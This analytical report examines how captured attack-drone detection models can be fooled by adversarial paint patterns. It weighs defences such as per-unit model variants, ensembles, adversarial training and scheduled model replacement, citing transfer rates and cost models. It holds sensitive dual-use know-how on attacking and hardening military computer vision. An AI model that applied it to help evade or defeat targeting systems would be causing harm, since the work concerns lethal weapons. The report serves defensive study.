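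It is unclear how far the programme had got by October 2026. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), proposals were due on 6 May 2025 and the programme was to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine more with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. On this schedule, even if work had begun on the day of the deadline, the drone exercises would have started no earlier than June 2026 and the programme would end no earlier than May 2027.

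### Would a net do the job?

Sceptics argue that a truck crew wants the drone to miss, and that nets, smoke, dummy trucks and jammers can all achieve this at lower cost than recovering drones, extracting weights and designing patterns. These defences also keep working when the other side updates its model, and they work against human pilots. On this view, an army with limited money should buy them first, and once it has them, a captured model adds little.

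The claim that camouflage nets and smoke cost less than adversarial patches is a judgement. Zhang and colleagues did not put a net over the Jeep or set off smoke beside it, so their trial does not show how either compares with the patches. The cheap alternatives they tried were static and changes to volume and sampling rate, all for radio. Nets can also require a lot of material, as the hundreds of kilometres of them in Zaporizhzhia suggest.

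Whether ordinary measures outlast a model update depends on how they work. A net that physically stops a drone will do so whatever software the drone runs. Thick smoke blocks an ordinary camera in the same way, although it blows away and has to be there when the drone arrives. But camouflage nets and dummies work by fooling a human or machine observer, and retraining can correct a model's mistakes. In the clearest test of this, retraining undid almost all of the radar reflectors' effect, even though nobody had optimised them against a model.

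Jamming is the weakest item on the list, because armies put models on drones so that they can keep working when jammed. Jamming could even help the crew of a truck painted with an adversarial pattern, because it cuts off the drone's pilot, who might have noticed the paint. A jammer and an adversarial pattern may therefore work better together than either does alone.

Good dummies fool people. Comiter gives the example of the inflatable tanks the Allies set up in 1944 to convince German photo interpreters that the invasion would land at Calais. A bright optimised pattern would instead attract a person's attention.

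### The reply

Analysts who take the threat seriously can answer the objection about cost by pointing out that a pattern has to be designed and tested only once. If, purely for illustration, that work cost $50,000 and printing cost $100 per truck, the total for 1,000 trucks would be $150 each. For a truck worth $50,000, the pattern would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing the truck by 0.3 percentage points.

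Plain stripes would cost only $100 per truck, so to justify the design work, the optimised pattern has to reduce the chance of loss by 0.1 percentage points more than stripes do. That is also a small improvement, though no outdoor trial has yet compared the two. If the other side changes its model after only 20 trucks have been painted, the cost of the optimised pattern rises to $2,600 per truck, and it has to cut the chance of loss by more than 5 percentage points.

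Repeating a pattern across a front also makes somebody more likely to notice it. Zhang and colleagues say that an attack works only once if the other side discovers it. An army can't both use the pattern rarely, as Comiter's careful enemy does, and spread its cost over many trucks.

The other reply is that the human check is disappearing. Let m be the share of drone attacks in which the model chooses the target and nobody is watching. Suppose the pattern lowers the chance of a hit by a in those attacks, but raises it by b in the rest, because it catches the pilot's eye. Painting the truck helps if

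m · a > (1 − m) · b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, that happens once m exceeds 0.2. The values of a and b are invented, and nobody has published measurements of either. Still, the formula shows how sceptics could be right about a war while pilots steer nearly every drone, yet be wrong a year later.

It is also unclear how much protection a human check provides. Comiter recommends that AI assist human operators instead of replacing them, to limit the effect of a successful attack. But people also misidentify what they see. In a story based on a real event, published in the defence outlet War on the Rocks, a US brigade won its battle but lost six soldiers, five tanks and five fighting vehicles to friendly fire, with no computer vision involved. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each target on a poor video feed may just accept the model's suggestion.

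## Experiments on giving units different models

If a force's drones run several different models, a pattern computed to fool one captured drone may fail against many of the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied this defense in a commercial setting, where a maker sells a model to many buyers and one dishonest buyer searches its own copy for inputs that fool it, hoping they will also fool another buyer's copy. For example, the attacker might experiment on its own self-driving car, then alter a road sign that the victim's car will pass. An army that studies a captured drone to decide how to paint its trucks is in a similar position.

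### Rewriting one model into many copies

Zhang, Xu and colleagues wanted many different copies of a classifier. Training each one from scratch with different random choices took 3,800 seconds on a data-centre processor, so they looked for a way to alter a finished model without retraining it.

Their best method leaves the original model alone and adds a small component that depends on a secret random number, different for each copy. For each class, the component multiplies the picture's pixels by several secret patterns and measures how far the results lie from the nearest steps on a fixed scale. It turns these distances into an extra score, which the copy adds to the original model's score for that class. The extra score rises and falls steeply when pixels change by tiny amounts. An attacker's search follows the steepest path, so it tends to end at a low point that the component has created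 near the original picture. Other copies have their low points elsewhere, so the altered picture usually fails to fool them.

A second method pairs each class with another at random, so an attacker who wants to lower one class's score must also lower its partner's. It allows at most n! different copies of a model with n classes, or 120 for a detector with five. In five of six tests, the method used on its own let more attacks carry over than separate training did.

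The table compares the first method with separate training. Each figure is the share of successful attacks on one copy that also fooled another.

| Pictures and attack | Trained separately (%) | Rewritten from one model (%) | Trained separately, then rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, HopSkipJump | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, boundary attack | 5.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Traffic signs, GeoDA | 7.8 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
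| Animals and vehicles, HopSkipJump | 5.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Animals and vehicles, boundary attack | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Animals and vehicles, GeoDA | 27.0 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

The first row is the paper's headline result, although the abstract gives 6.5 percent instead of 7.0 for separate training. It is also the most favourable. Rewriting alone did not help against GeoDA on traffic signs.

Rewriting lowered accuracy from 95.8 to 95.3 percent on traffic signs and from 96.3 to 94.5 percent on animals and vehicles. It added 0.4 milliseconds to the 3.5 milliseconds the classifier took per picture.

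### Why these rates may not hold for paint

All three attacks in the table work without access to the model's weights. The attacker submits pictures, sees only the label returned for each, and looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. Zhang, Xu and colleagues assume that secure hardware hides the weights, but a captured drone may lack that protection. An enemy who can read the model file might be able to distinguish the added component from the original model, which all the rewritten copies share, and attack the original.

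A painted pattern could have the same effect even if the enemy never separates the two. The pits depend on exact pixel values, which change with slight shifts in angle or light. A pattern optimised over many views therefore can't rely on a pit, so the search will tend to find weaknesses of the original model. Painted patterns can also be much stronger than the small changes in these tests, and stronger attacks generally transfer better. The real rate for rewritten drone detectors could be far above 0.5 percent, and perhaps above the rate for separately trained ones, which at least have different weights throughout.

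### What a low transfer rate is worth

Suppose the rates do hold, five versions are equally common, and the attack always works on the captured one (w = 1). Under F = w·s + t·(1 − s), the attack fools 25.2 percent of the force at a transfer rate of 6.5 percent and 20.4 percent at 0.5 percent. Cutting the transfer rate to a thirteenth protects fewer than five more units in every hundred, because 20 in every hundred run the captured version and are fooled at either rate.

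| Number of versions | Share fooled if t = 6.5% | Share fooled if t = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.2% | 20.4% |
| 20 | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% | 0.6% |

A very low transfer rate is therefore useful mainly to a force with very many versions of its model. Rewriting suits such a force because each additional version needs only about 2 kilobytes of storage and no training.

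### An enemy with several versions

An army that loses drones every week will lose more than one version of its model. If the enemy recovers k usable drones at random from a force with V equally common versions, the expected share of the force that runs a captured version is 1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵏ. With five versions, this share is 67 percent after five recoveries and 89 percent after ten. With 1,000 versions, it is 1 percent after ten.

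Capturing several versions also helps the enemy attack the ones it has not captured. The two small classifiers from the theory section, 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.1, both give the picture (0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.2, but an attack built on the first fails on the second. An attacker with both can average their gradients. The weights on the second pixel cancel out, so the attacker leaves that pixel alone and darkens only the first. The new picture, (0.4, 0.4), scores −0.1 on both classifiers, and it will also fool any third version that gives the original picture the same score and relies on the first pixel as heavily. Averaging over captured versions removes the weaknesses specific to each one and leaves those they share, which other versions are likely to have too.

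Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried this on copies, assuming the attackers had worked out the copies' weights. The attackers averaged the copies' outputs, made pictures to attack the average, and kept only those that fooled every copy they held. The more copies the attackers held, the more often those pictures fooled a new copy.

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found that the success rate against the original rewriting method rose linearly with the number of copies, so an attacker with enough of them would eventually always succeed. Their improved version varies the strength of the added component from picture to picture, making it strong when the model's two highest scores are close together or very far apart, and almost absent in between. Against this version, the success rate levelled off at about 15 percent, even with forty copies. If an enemy held forty of 1,000 copies,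 an attack at that rate would fool about 18 percent of the force.

The 15 percent figure comes from one attack on one set of small images. In a second attack, the success rate rose slowly as the number of copies increased to ten, and the researchers could not tell whether it would level off.

The improved version also made the attacker's own copy harder to fool, cutting HopSkipJump's success rate on it from 97.5 to 44.3 percent. Zhang, Fang and Chang explain that the search may go round in circles because the pits change as the picture does. This could be gradient masking, as with the heavily quantised models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. One of the thirteen had deliberately scrambled the gradients. An intelligence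 service that knew about the added component would presumably design its attack accordingly.

### Models that each device makes for itself

Makers can also have each device create its own models. In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) start with a factory model that they assume the enemy has stolen. Each device makes several copies of it, adds random changes to every weight, and retrains each copy on stored pictures until its accuracy recovers. The device then runs all the copies together and outputs the majority label. If the copies disagree too much, the device can refer the image to a person.

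They tested this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier drawing 30 watts, a more powerful relative of the boards in Russian drones. The board needed about 45 minutes to make 20 traffic-sign models. Retraining the factory model took 12 or 13 passes through the pictures, compared with 22 for training from scratch.

Attacks built on the factory model always fooled it, but the 20 new models together resisted up to 98 percent of them. Accuracy on ordinary traffic signs stayed at about 97 percent, roughly the factory model's level, so almost the only drawback was the extra computation. Running 20 models on every picture is slow, so the researchers ran them one at a time and stopped once enough agreed. This took between 3.1 and 8.4 models on average, depending on how much agreement they required.

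Asking a person works less well on a drone. The traffic-sign system resisted nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate of 4 percent, assuming the person never made a mistake. At 25 frames a second, that rate would mean one false alarm every second.

Song and colleagues exclude attackers who have access to the device, since they could do worse things to a car than fool its camera. An enemy that captures a drone wants to defeat other drones, whose models it has never seen. The idea still applies, but the enemy gets more from each capture because the drone would carry 20 related models to average over, the factory model and the training pictures. In the RAND experiment, the training pictures and the architecture together were nearly as useful as the weights. Song and colleagues did not test attacks built on one device's 20 models against another device's models.

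Retraining the models in the factory would keep the training pictures out of enemy hands. Song and colleagues consider this a weaker defense because the models no longer change after the sale. That hardly matters for an attack drone that flies only once.

Their attacks also used the smallest changes that would fool the factory model. When they allowed larger changes to small colour pictures, more attacks also fooled a new model, so the 98 percent figure is probably too optimistic for attacks that use paint.

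### Switching between models over a network

In *EI-MTD*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020) put a different model on each of six Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and connected them to a PC by Bluetooth. For each picture, the PC randomly chose which of the six would classify it, using probabilities it had calculated from each model's accuracy and resistance to attack. The attacker did not have the models' weights and did not know which model would classify the picture.

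The researchers trained a large model to resist attacks, then trained the six small models to imitate it. During this second stage, they penalised the small models when their gradients pointed in similar directions. The penalty targets the cosine that determines transfer in Demontis and colleagues' rule. With the penalty at full strength, the system classified 56 percent of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 27 percent without it.

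Many attacks still carried over from one model to another. Attacks built on a small model, MobileNetV2, fooled the two models of the same family 70 to 74 percent of the time and the other four 47 to 59 percent of the time. Against the strongest attack method, switching models reduced the attacker's success rate from 71.3 percent for a single MobileNetV2 to 58.9 percent.

Switching can also mean using weaker models. The best of the six classified 68.9 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. With the probabilities the PC chose for the case where every picture is an attack, average accuracy on ordinary pictures would be 65.1 percent.

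An attack drone cannot send each frame to a PC, especially under jamming. It could carry all six models and switch between them on board, but then one capture would expose all six. Song and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier scheme that chose among three to six known models, because an attacker may find one input that fools them all. Qian and colleagues' results are more useful as evidence about models on separate drones. If about half of attacks carry over between models trained to differ, adding more models of this kind will not bring the share of drones fooled much below half.

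### Training models to fail differently

Other researchers have trained groups of models, called ensembles, that vote on each answer. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) reports that even an ensemble trained without special methods can resist attacks somewhat better than a single model. A force could instead put each model on a different drone.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) introduces a method called ADP, which trains the models in an ensemble to agree on the right answer but score the wrong ones differently. Given a picture of a truck, one model might rank "bus" second and another "building", so an attack that pushes the first towards "bus" should have less effect on the second. However, a detector with five classes has only four wrong answers for any picture, so at most four models can differ completely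 in this way.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out a way to check such a claim. If ADP reduces transfer, attacks built on a surrogate should fail against it. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented ADP along with twelve other defences. Their main lesson from ADP was that an attacker must choose and tune the search method well, for example by letting it run long enough. In that test the attacker knew the whole ensemble, which is like capturing every version. The result rules out ADP as protection for a drone that carries all the members, but it doesn't show how well an attack on one member would work on a drone that carries a different one.

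*DVERGE* (2020), which DARPA funded, targets shared weaknesses more directly. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes DVERGE's training rule. For example, the method slightly alters a picture of a bus until the first model's inner layers respond as they would to a truck, although a person still sees a bus. The second model then learns to label this picture "bus" and so to ignore the cue that misled the first. Every model in the group does this with every other.

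This fits the theory that attacks transfer because of fragile features in the training images. However, the work grows quickly with the number of models. Six models have 30 such pairings, counting each direction separately, and fifty have 2,450.

A maker who cannot afford that could start from different pretrained models and train them on different pictures. Mamede and colleagues' 2026 deepfake experiments support this, at least against attacks that have to survive a change of view. Small changes to the training recipe are unlikely to be enough, because attacks built on the public backbone still worked well in Arakelyan and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

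### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared weaknesses long before it arose in AI models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method assumes that the programs will fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, put each program through 200 acceptance tests, and then ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

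Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right in more than 99 percent of cases. But in some cases as many as eight failed together. Even if every program had failed 1 percent of the time, which is more often than any of them did, eight independent failures would coincide only about once in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment.

Knight and Leveson suspected in advance that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misrepresenting it.

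The experiment's results may even be too optimistic for drone models, because the test inputs were random, while an enemy searches for inputs that defeat as many versions as possible. Models trained on the same photographs also have more in common than programs written by students who worked independently.

It would be hard to prove that a force's units fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures have to be extremely rare. In the theory section's example of six drones with randomly assigned versions, the chance that all six fail was 0.0003 if their failures were independent. Testers would need to run about 10,000 six-drone attacks to expect even three such failures.

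Extra versions of ordinary software have become cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people now use language models to write many versions of the same program. This could help a maker vary the code that crops frames or guides the drone, but it doesn't reduce the cost of training different detectors.

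### Hardening one shared model

Instead of varying the model, a maker can give every drone the same one and make it harder to fool. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the engineers attack the model while they train it. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as:

minimise, over θ, the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the theory section. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model labels even the changed picture correctly. Each step of the inner search needs its own gradient, so training with ten steps per picture takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

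The result depends on S, the set of changes the engineers allow. Song and colleagues object that attackers can use changes the training did not cover, and can study the hardened model once they have it. A model hardened against faint noise across the whole picture may still miss a truck with a bright poster on its roof, unless it was also trained on posters.

Qian and colleagues hardened a large model first and had the small ones imitate it, because Mądry and colleagues had found that larger models resist attacks better. On attacked pictures, the resulting small models were about 33 percentage points more accurate than normally trained ones. Switching between the models then reduced the attacker's success by a further 12 points. The two figures come from different tests, and the first includes the effect of the penalty for similar gradients, but hardening seems to account for most of the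 improvement.

Whether hardening or diversity works better depends largely on the transfer rate. Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifier got 54 percent of pictures wrong under their strongest white-box attack. The theory section's table assumes an attack that works 90 percent of the time on the captured version. With five ordinary versions in use, that attack fools 58 percent of units if half of attacks transfer, and 26 percent if a tenth do. On these numbers, hardening is slightly better in the first case and diversity is much better in the second. These figures come from small pictures, so they are only a rough guide for drones.

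Hardening also helps against an enemy who has captured nothing and develops attacks using a public model, whereas giving units different versions does not reliably help in that case. But drones with the same hardened model will still tend to fail together when an attack works.

A maker can harden a model first and then derive different versions from it, as Qian and colleagues did. The maker should test this combination against attacks designed for it, because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training resisted attacks less well than adversarial training alone.

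### What many versions cost

Computing may be the smallest cost of giving units different models. Producing fifty versions of the classifier that Zhang, Xu and colleagues used would take about 53 hours on one processor, at 3,800 seconds each, and storing them would take less than 4 gigabytes. A real detector would need more time and storage, but a maker could still afford it.

Flight tests are harder to repeat. If every version had to pass the Ukrainian test, which requires two hits in three attempts, fifty versions would need 150 flights. Three attempts are also too few to compare versions. A version that hits its target 80 percent of the time would fail the test about 10 percent of the time, so the ministry would reject about five of fifty such versions by chance. A version that hits only half the time would still have a 50 percent chance of passing.

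The ministry could instead approve the method that produces the versions and test-fly only a sample of them, which is easier to justify if the versions perform alike. On traffic signs, the accuracy of rewritten copies had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for separately trained ones. Rewriting is therefore easier to approve, although it may protect less well once the enemy can read the file.

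Support costs continue after approval. When the army wants the detector to recognise a new vehicle, a maker with separately trained versions has to retrain and check every one. With rewriting, the maker retrains one model and adds the small components again. Crews may also report faults that occur in only some versions, so the maker has to know which version each drone carries.

Those records could also help an army find out where an attack came from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack built on one rewritten copy carries traces of that copy's added component, which would let the maker work out which copy the attack was built on. An army could then learn from an adversarial pattern painted on a truck which of its drones the enemy had studied. But painting the pattern and viewing it through a distant camera would probably erase the traces, through the same loss of detail that makes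 the component a doubtful defence outdoors.

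## Evidence on replacing models after a capture

Rotation protects a force that retires each model version before the enemy's countermeasure is ready.

### The race in days

Suppose a force fields each version for L days, the enemy recovers a readable copy on day c, and exploitation takes E days. The countermeasure arrives on day c + E, which leaves the force exposed for

L − c − E days

or not at all if the result is negative.

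In one example, a version stays in the field for 75 days and an adversary captures a copy on day 10. If exploitation takes 150 days, the countermeasure is ready on day 160, 85 days after the force retired the version. If it takes 14 days, the countermeasure is ready on day 24, and the force is exposed for the remaining 51 days. The table shows the days of exposure for other combinations, also with a capture on day 10.

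| Life of the version | Exploitation in 14 days | Exploitation in 60 days | Exploitation in 150 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 156 | 110 | 20 |
| 75 days | 51 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 days | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The more drones a force loses, the sooner the enemy is likely to capture a readable model. If the force loses 20 a day and one in 500 reaches the enemy with a readable model, the average wait for the first capture is 25 days. If it loses 200 a day, the wait is two and a half days. A force that uses drones in large numbers should therefore plan as if the enemy gets each model version almost immediately.

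### How long a countermeasure takes

The 150 and 75 days in the example are the midpoints of estimates by specialists at an institution under Ukraine's Defence Ministry, who take apart recovered Russian weapons and help develop countermeasures. In October 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* reported their estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. On these figures, even if a drone is recovered on its first day in service, the countermeasure is ready at least a month after the next modification. The specialists call the interval before an effective response a "window of opportunity" for Russia.

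Their estimate is for whole weapons. They map a drone's internal systems, trace its components to the manufacturers and work out what each part does. They lack specialised equipment, and some chips are nearly impossible to decipher without information that the manufacturers often refuse to share. Someone may then have to build a new jammer or interceptor.

An enemy who can read the weights can design a pattern without most of this work. The TNO patches for aircraft took about 30 hours each to compute, and printing and testing might add a week or two. The 14 days in the example are a guess, but plausible if the model file is unencrypted. If the enemy has to recover the weights by measuring a chip's signals, exploitation could take as long as it does for a whole weapon, or fail.

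A modified drone does not necessarily carry a new AI model. If Russia changes the engine and keeps the detector, a pattern that fools the detector still works. Nobody has published how long either army keeps one version of a model in service.

The enemy may also recover a drone before its general release. In 2025 the institution received an intact Geran-3, a jet-powered attack drone that had run out of fuel and landed in sand. It carried a camera and a modem for relaying video and commands between drones. Jet-powered drones began to attack Ukraine daily only in the summer of 2026. If a trial drone carries the final version of a model and the enemy recovers it 180 days before release, even a 150-day exploitation ends a month before release, and the defender is exposed for all 75 days. A maker can avoid this by training a new version between the trials and mass production.

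### Whether old attacks stop working

All these calculations assume that a pattern built for the old version fails on the new one. But the transfer experiments showed that a version fine-tuned from the same public model may have the same weakness. Retraining from scratch may not remove it either.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) studies how to replace a leaked classifier without new training data. It argues that starting from different random weights, or training on the images in a different order, tends to produce a model with much the same weaknesses. It also argues that changing the architecture is not guaranteed to help, and that the maker has only a limited number of good architectures to use.

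Part of Ding and colleagues' argument rests on a simple linear classifier, for which training always ends at the same model, whereas training a deep network can produce different models. When Song and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, attacks built on the first fooled it about 7 percent of the time for digits and road signs and 17 percent for small colour pictures. Those attacks used the smallest changes that fooled the first network. Paint on a truck can make larger changes, so Ding and colleagues' pessimism is probably the better guide there.

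*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) tested regular replacement directly. Its system makes ten variants of one base model, much as Song and colleagues' devices do, but retrains each on rotated or shifted versions of the training pictures. It also trains some variants on attacked pictures. After 1,000 queries, ten new variants replace the old ones.

The researchers built attacks by querying the first pool and tried the successful ones on the next four. About 87 percent of them failed on handwritten digits, but only about 21 percent failed on small colour pictures, so 79 percent still worked. If a pattern fooled the old version 90 percent of the time and carried over at the 79 percent rate, it would fool the new version 71 percent of the time. The force in the 150-day example would then have gained very little by replacing its model in time.

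The common base model is a likely reason. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) reports the figures in the next table, which give the share of successful attacks on one variant that also fooled another when neither had been trained on attacked pictures. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and SPSA is an attack that works from the model's outputs.

| Pictures and attack | Variants retrained on the same pictures (%) | Variants retrained on altered pictures (%) |
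|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 88 | 80 |
| Digits, SPSA | 52 | 40 |
| Colour pictures, FGSM | 95 | 86 |
| Colour pictures, SPSA | 84 | 78 |

Rotating and shifting the pictures helped a little. Training some of the variants on attacked pictures lowered the rates further, but training all of them that way raised the rates again because the variants became more alike.

Later tests by other researchers were mostly unfavourable. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, attacked Morphence and several similar defences in malware detectors. They trained four different kinds of surrogate model and used only attacks that fooled at least three of the four. Without inside knowledge of the target, their best success rate was about 96 percent on each of two sets of Android apps and 42 percent on a set of Windows programs.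 Most of the defences did no better than a single hardened model.

In one of these tests, on Windows programs where the attacker could add features to a file but not remove any, attacks built on surrogates evaded Morphence only about 1 percent of the time. Attacks that queried the system directly still succeeded. Rashid and Such also report that an attacker could evade Morphence after exceeding the query budget that triggers a new pool. The tests used software files rather than images, so the percentages do not carry over to drones, but they are a reason to doubt results that only a defence's inventors have reported.

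Another approach is to detect attacks computed on an old model, since some will still work on its replacement. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Neo, which mixes different computer-generated images into the training classes of each version, slightly shifting the boundaries between classes. An attack computed on a retired version tends to fit that version too closely, and Neo filters inputs for this mismatch. In tests that ranged from face recognition to cancer images, Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive leaks. Attacks designed to get around the filter typically reduced that number by less than one. Existing methods for training groups of dissimilar models did not reliably withstand even one leak.

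Ding and colleagues, from the same group, later found that attacks still transfer between versions at a high rate when the extra pictures are chosen at random, around 90 percent in one example, and that the filter loses its effect as more versions leak. They instead search for pictures that make each new version differ from all the leaked ones. In their simplified theory, the second version can be completely immune to attacks built on the first, but the guarantee weakens with each further version because the attacker can combine all the leaked ones. Replacing models this way delays the problem, and a force that loses drones every day could quickly use up its good versions.

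Neo was meant for a model on a company's server, and Shan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot easily get a similar model elsewhere. That assumption fails for a drone whose maker fine-tuned a public detector. A drone would also need enough computing power to run a filter for every leaked version. On the other hand, a match from a filter could help mark a truck as military, as stripes might.

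### How fast forces retrain

The most detailed public figures come from the US Navy's Project AMMO, which updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, cut update time by 97 percent, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

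Domino Data Lab, the main contractor, claims a larger improvement. Its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that retraining takes 6 days instead of 12 months, and deployment to the vehicles takes another 6 days instead of 6 months. If the steps run one after the other, the total fell from 18 months to 12 days. The company says it achieved these reductions while meeting strict accreditation rules.

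The Navy has kept paying for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported one award, and Baird Maritime's *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system* reported a 2026 contract worth up to $99.7 million. The Navy intends to use the software in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reports that the software should also monitor the models in the field, so that operators can spot failures and send corrections during a mission.

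Replacing the model in 12 days would be fast enough if the adversary needed 14 days to exploit it and the force learned of the capture on the day it happened. If the force learned 30 days later, the new version would arrive on day 42, after units had been exposed for 28 days.

A force that retrains slowly can keep finished versions in reserve. Amich and Eshete give a condition for their pools that also applies here. If producing a new version takes P days and each version serves for L days, then K spare versions cover the wait only if

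K · L > P

If L is 75 days, the old 18-month cycle would require eight spares and the 12-day cycle only one. A force on the 18-month cycle would also have to train several versions at once to keep its reserve from running out.

The AMMO figures come from the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit and their contractors, and it is unclear whether the reported times include collecting and labelling the new sonar images. The updates were also meant to recognise more threats rather than to replace captured models. A Navy officer quoted by the trade site Verdict said the new models "were trained against an expanded threat environment". No published AMMO test measures whether an attack built on one version fails on the next.

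Comparable figures are missing for Ukraine, whose drones are much closer to the case of a captured edge model. Developers probably have enough images, since a drone filming at 25 frames a second records 5,000 frames in 200 seconds. But those frames may show only one truck, and developers need footage of many vehicles in different places. People also have to check the labels.

### Getting a new version to the front

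A replacement model protects units only once they are running it. An underwater drone normally returns to its crew, who can update it. Latent AI, another AMMO contractor, says its platform can also deliver updates over the air. But a small attack drone may stay in storage until the day it flies, and jamming can block an update after launch.

Attack drones have the advantage that each flies only once, so the old version disappears as crews use up their stock. If a brigade holds 1,000 drones, uses 50 a day and flies the oldest first, it will use up the old version 20 days after deliveries switch to the new one. With a 14-day exploitation time, the enemy can use its countermeasure for six days even if the maker switches versions on the day of the capture. Crews can shorten that period by updating stored drones from a laptop before launch.

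Song and colleagues' devices don't need new models delivered, because they retrain their own when idle and replace the oldest first. A drone stored in its box has no power for retraining, but a sensor post or a vehicle might.

Approval takes time too. If the makers of the 70 or more AI systems in Ukrainian use each replaced their model monthly and repeated the three-attempt flight test, the testers would have to fly at least 210 test attacks a month. They could instead run new versions on recorded video and fly only a sample, but they might then approve a model that works on old footage and fails in the air. A bad update would weaken every unit that installed it, so a cautious force would send each update to a few units first, which would delay it for the rest.

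During the changeover, some units still run the captured version. The share of the force that fails is still F = t + s · (w − t), where s is now the share that has not updated. If that share is 30 percent, and the attack fools 90 percent of those units (w) and 10 percent of the updated ones (t), it fools 34 percent of the force. The mixture gives some of the protection of model diversity, but commanders have to know which crews still have the old version, or they may send those crews against the painted vehicles.

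The update channel is itself worth capturing. If the enemy seizes a crew's laptop that can still log in, it can download each new version on the day of release, so c is zero every time and it no longer needs to recover drones. Digital signatures stop the enemy from passing off its own model as an official update, but they don't stop it from reading a genuine one. The maker can encrypt each update for one device and cut off lost devices, but this works only if somebody reports the loss. An enemy who stole the maker's signing key could do more harm by sending a sabotaged model to every unit, a risk that a force without remote updates does not run.

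### Finding out about a capture

Neo and the method by Ding and colleagues both start when the owner detects a leak. It is fair to assume that the owner of a server will detect one, since access logs and intrusion alarms may show that somebody copied the file. But if a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy can copy its storage without setting off an alarm or leaving any trace on the maker's network.

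Crews know which drones failed to return, but almost no attack drones return. A force that counts every missing drone as captured has to replace its model constantly, but if it counts only confirmed captures, it will miss most of them. It could instead grade each loss by how likely the drone was to survive intact. A drone probably exploded if a truck fills its last video frame. One that lost its link at high altitude with half its battery left may have landed in one piece, as the Geran-3 did.

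Replacing models only after known captures fails when a capture goes unrecorded. Suppose the enemy recovers an intact drone on day 10 and the crew logs it as destroyed. The model isn't replaced, and from day 24 the countermeasure works until somebody notices that the drones are failing. A fixed schedule at least limits the damage to the 51 days in the example. It would be safest to replace the model on schedule, and sooner after any loss that looks like a capture.

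A force may take a long time to notice the failures. Suppose drones normally lock on in 80 percent of attacks, and a pattern cuts this to 10 percent against the vehicles that carry it. If a tenth of vehicles carry it, the overall rate drops to 73 percent. Because the rate also fluctuates by chance, the force would need about 130 attacks for a drop of that size to reach twice the standard error. If only one vehicle in a hundred carries the pattern, the drop is 0.7 points, and the force would need about 13,000 attacks. These estimates apply only if the force records every failure, which may not be possible when a detector overlooks a truck and no person is watching.

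Comparing several models on the same footage could be quicker. Song and colleagues trained 20 new models and tested them on attacks built using an old one. The new models disagreed with each other on 51 percent of the attacks, which would have raised an alarm, and nearly all the remaining attacks fooled none of them. A drone may not have the computing power to run 20 models, but analysts could run them on recorded video at a base. They would have to check each vehicle on which the models disagreed, because poor video and unusual vehicles would also cause disagreements.

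Such a comparison could also help show whether the enemy used a stolen model or found a disguise that works by chance. If a painted truck fools the fielded version but separately trained models still detect it, the enemy may have designed the paint using a captured copy. If it fools all of them about equally, the disguise is more likely to be something unlike their training data, though an adversarial pattern that transfers well between models would give the same result. Neo's filters might also show which version the enemy had studied, but paint and distance could erase the evidence, as with the traces in rewritten copies.
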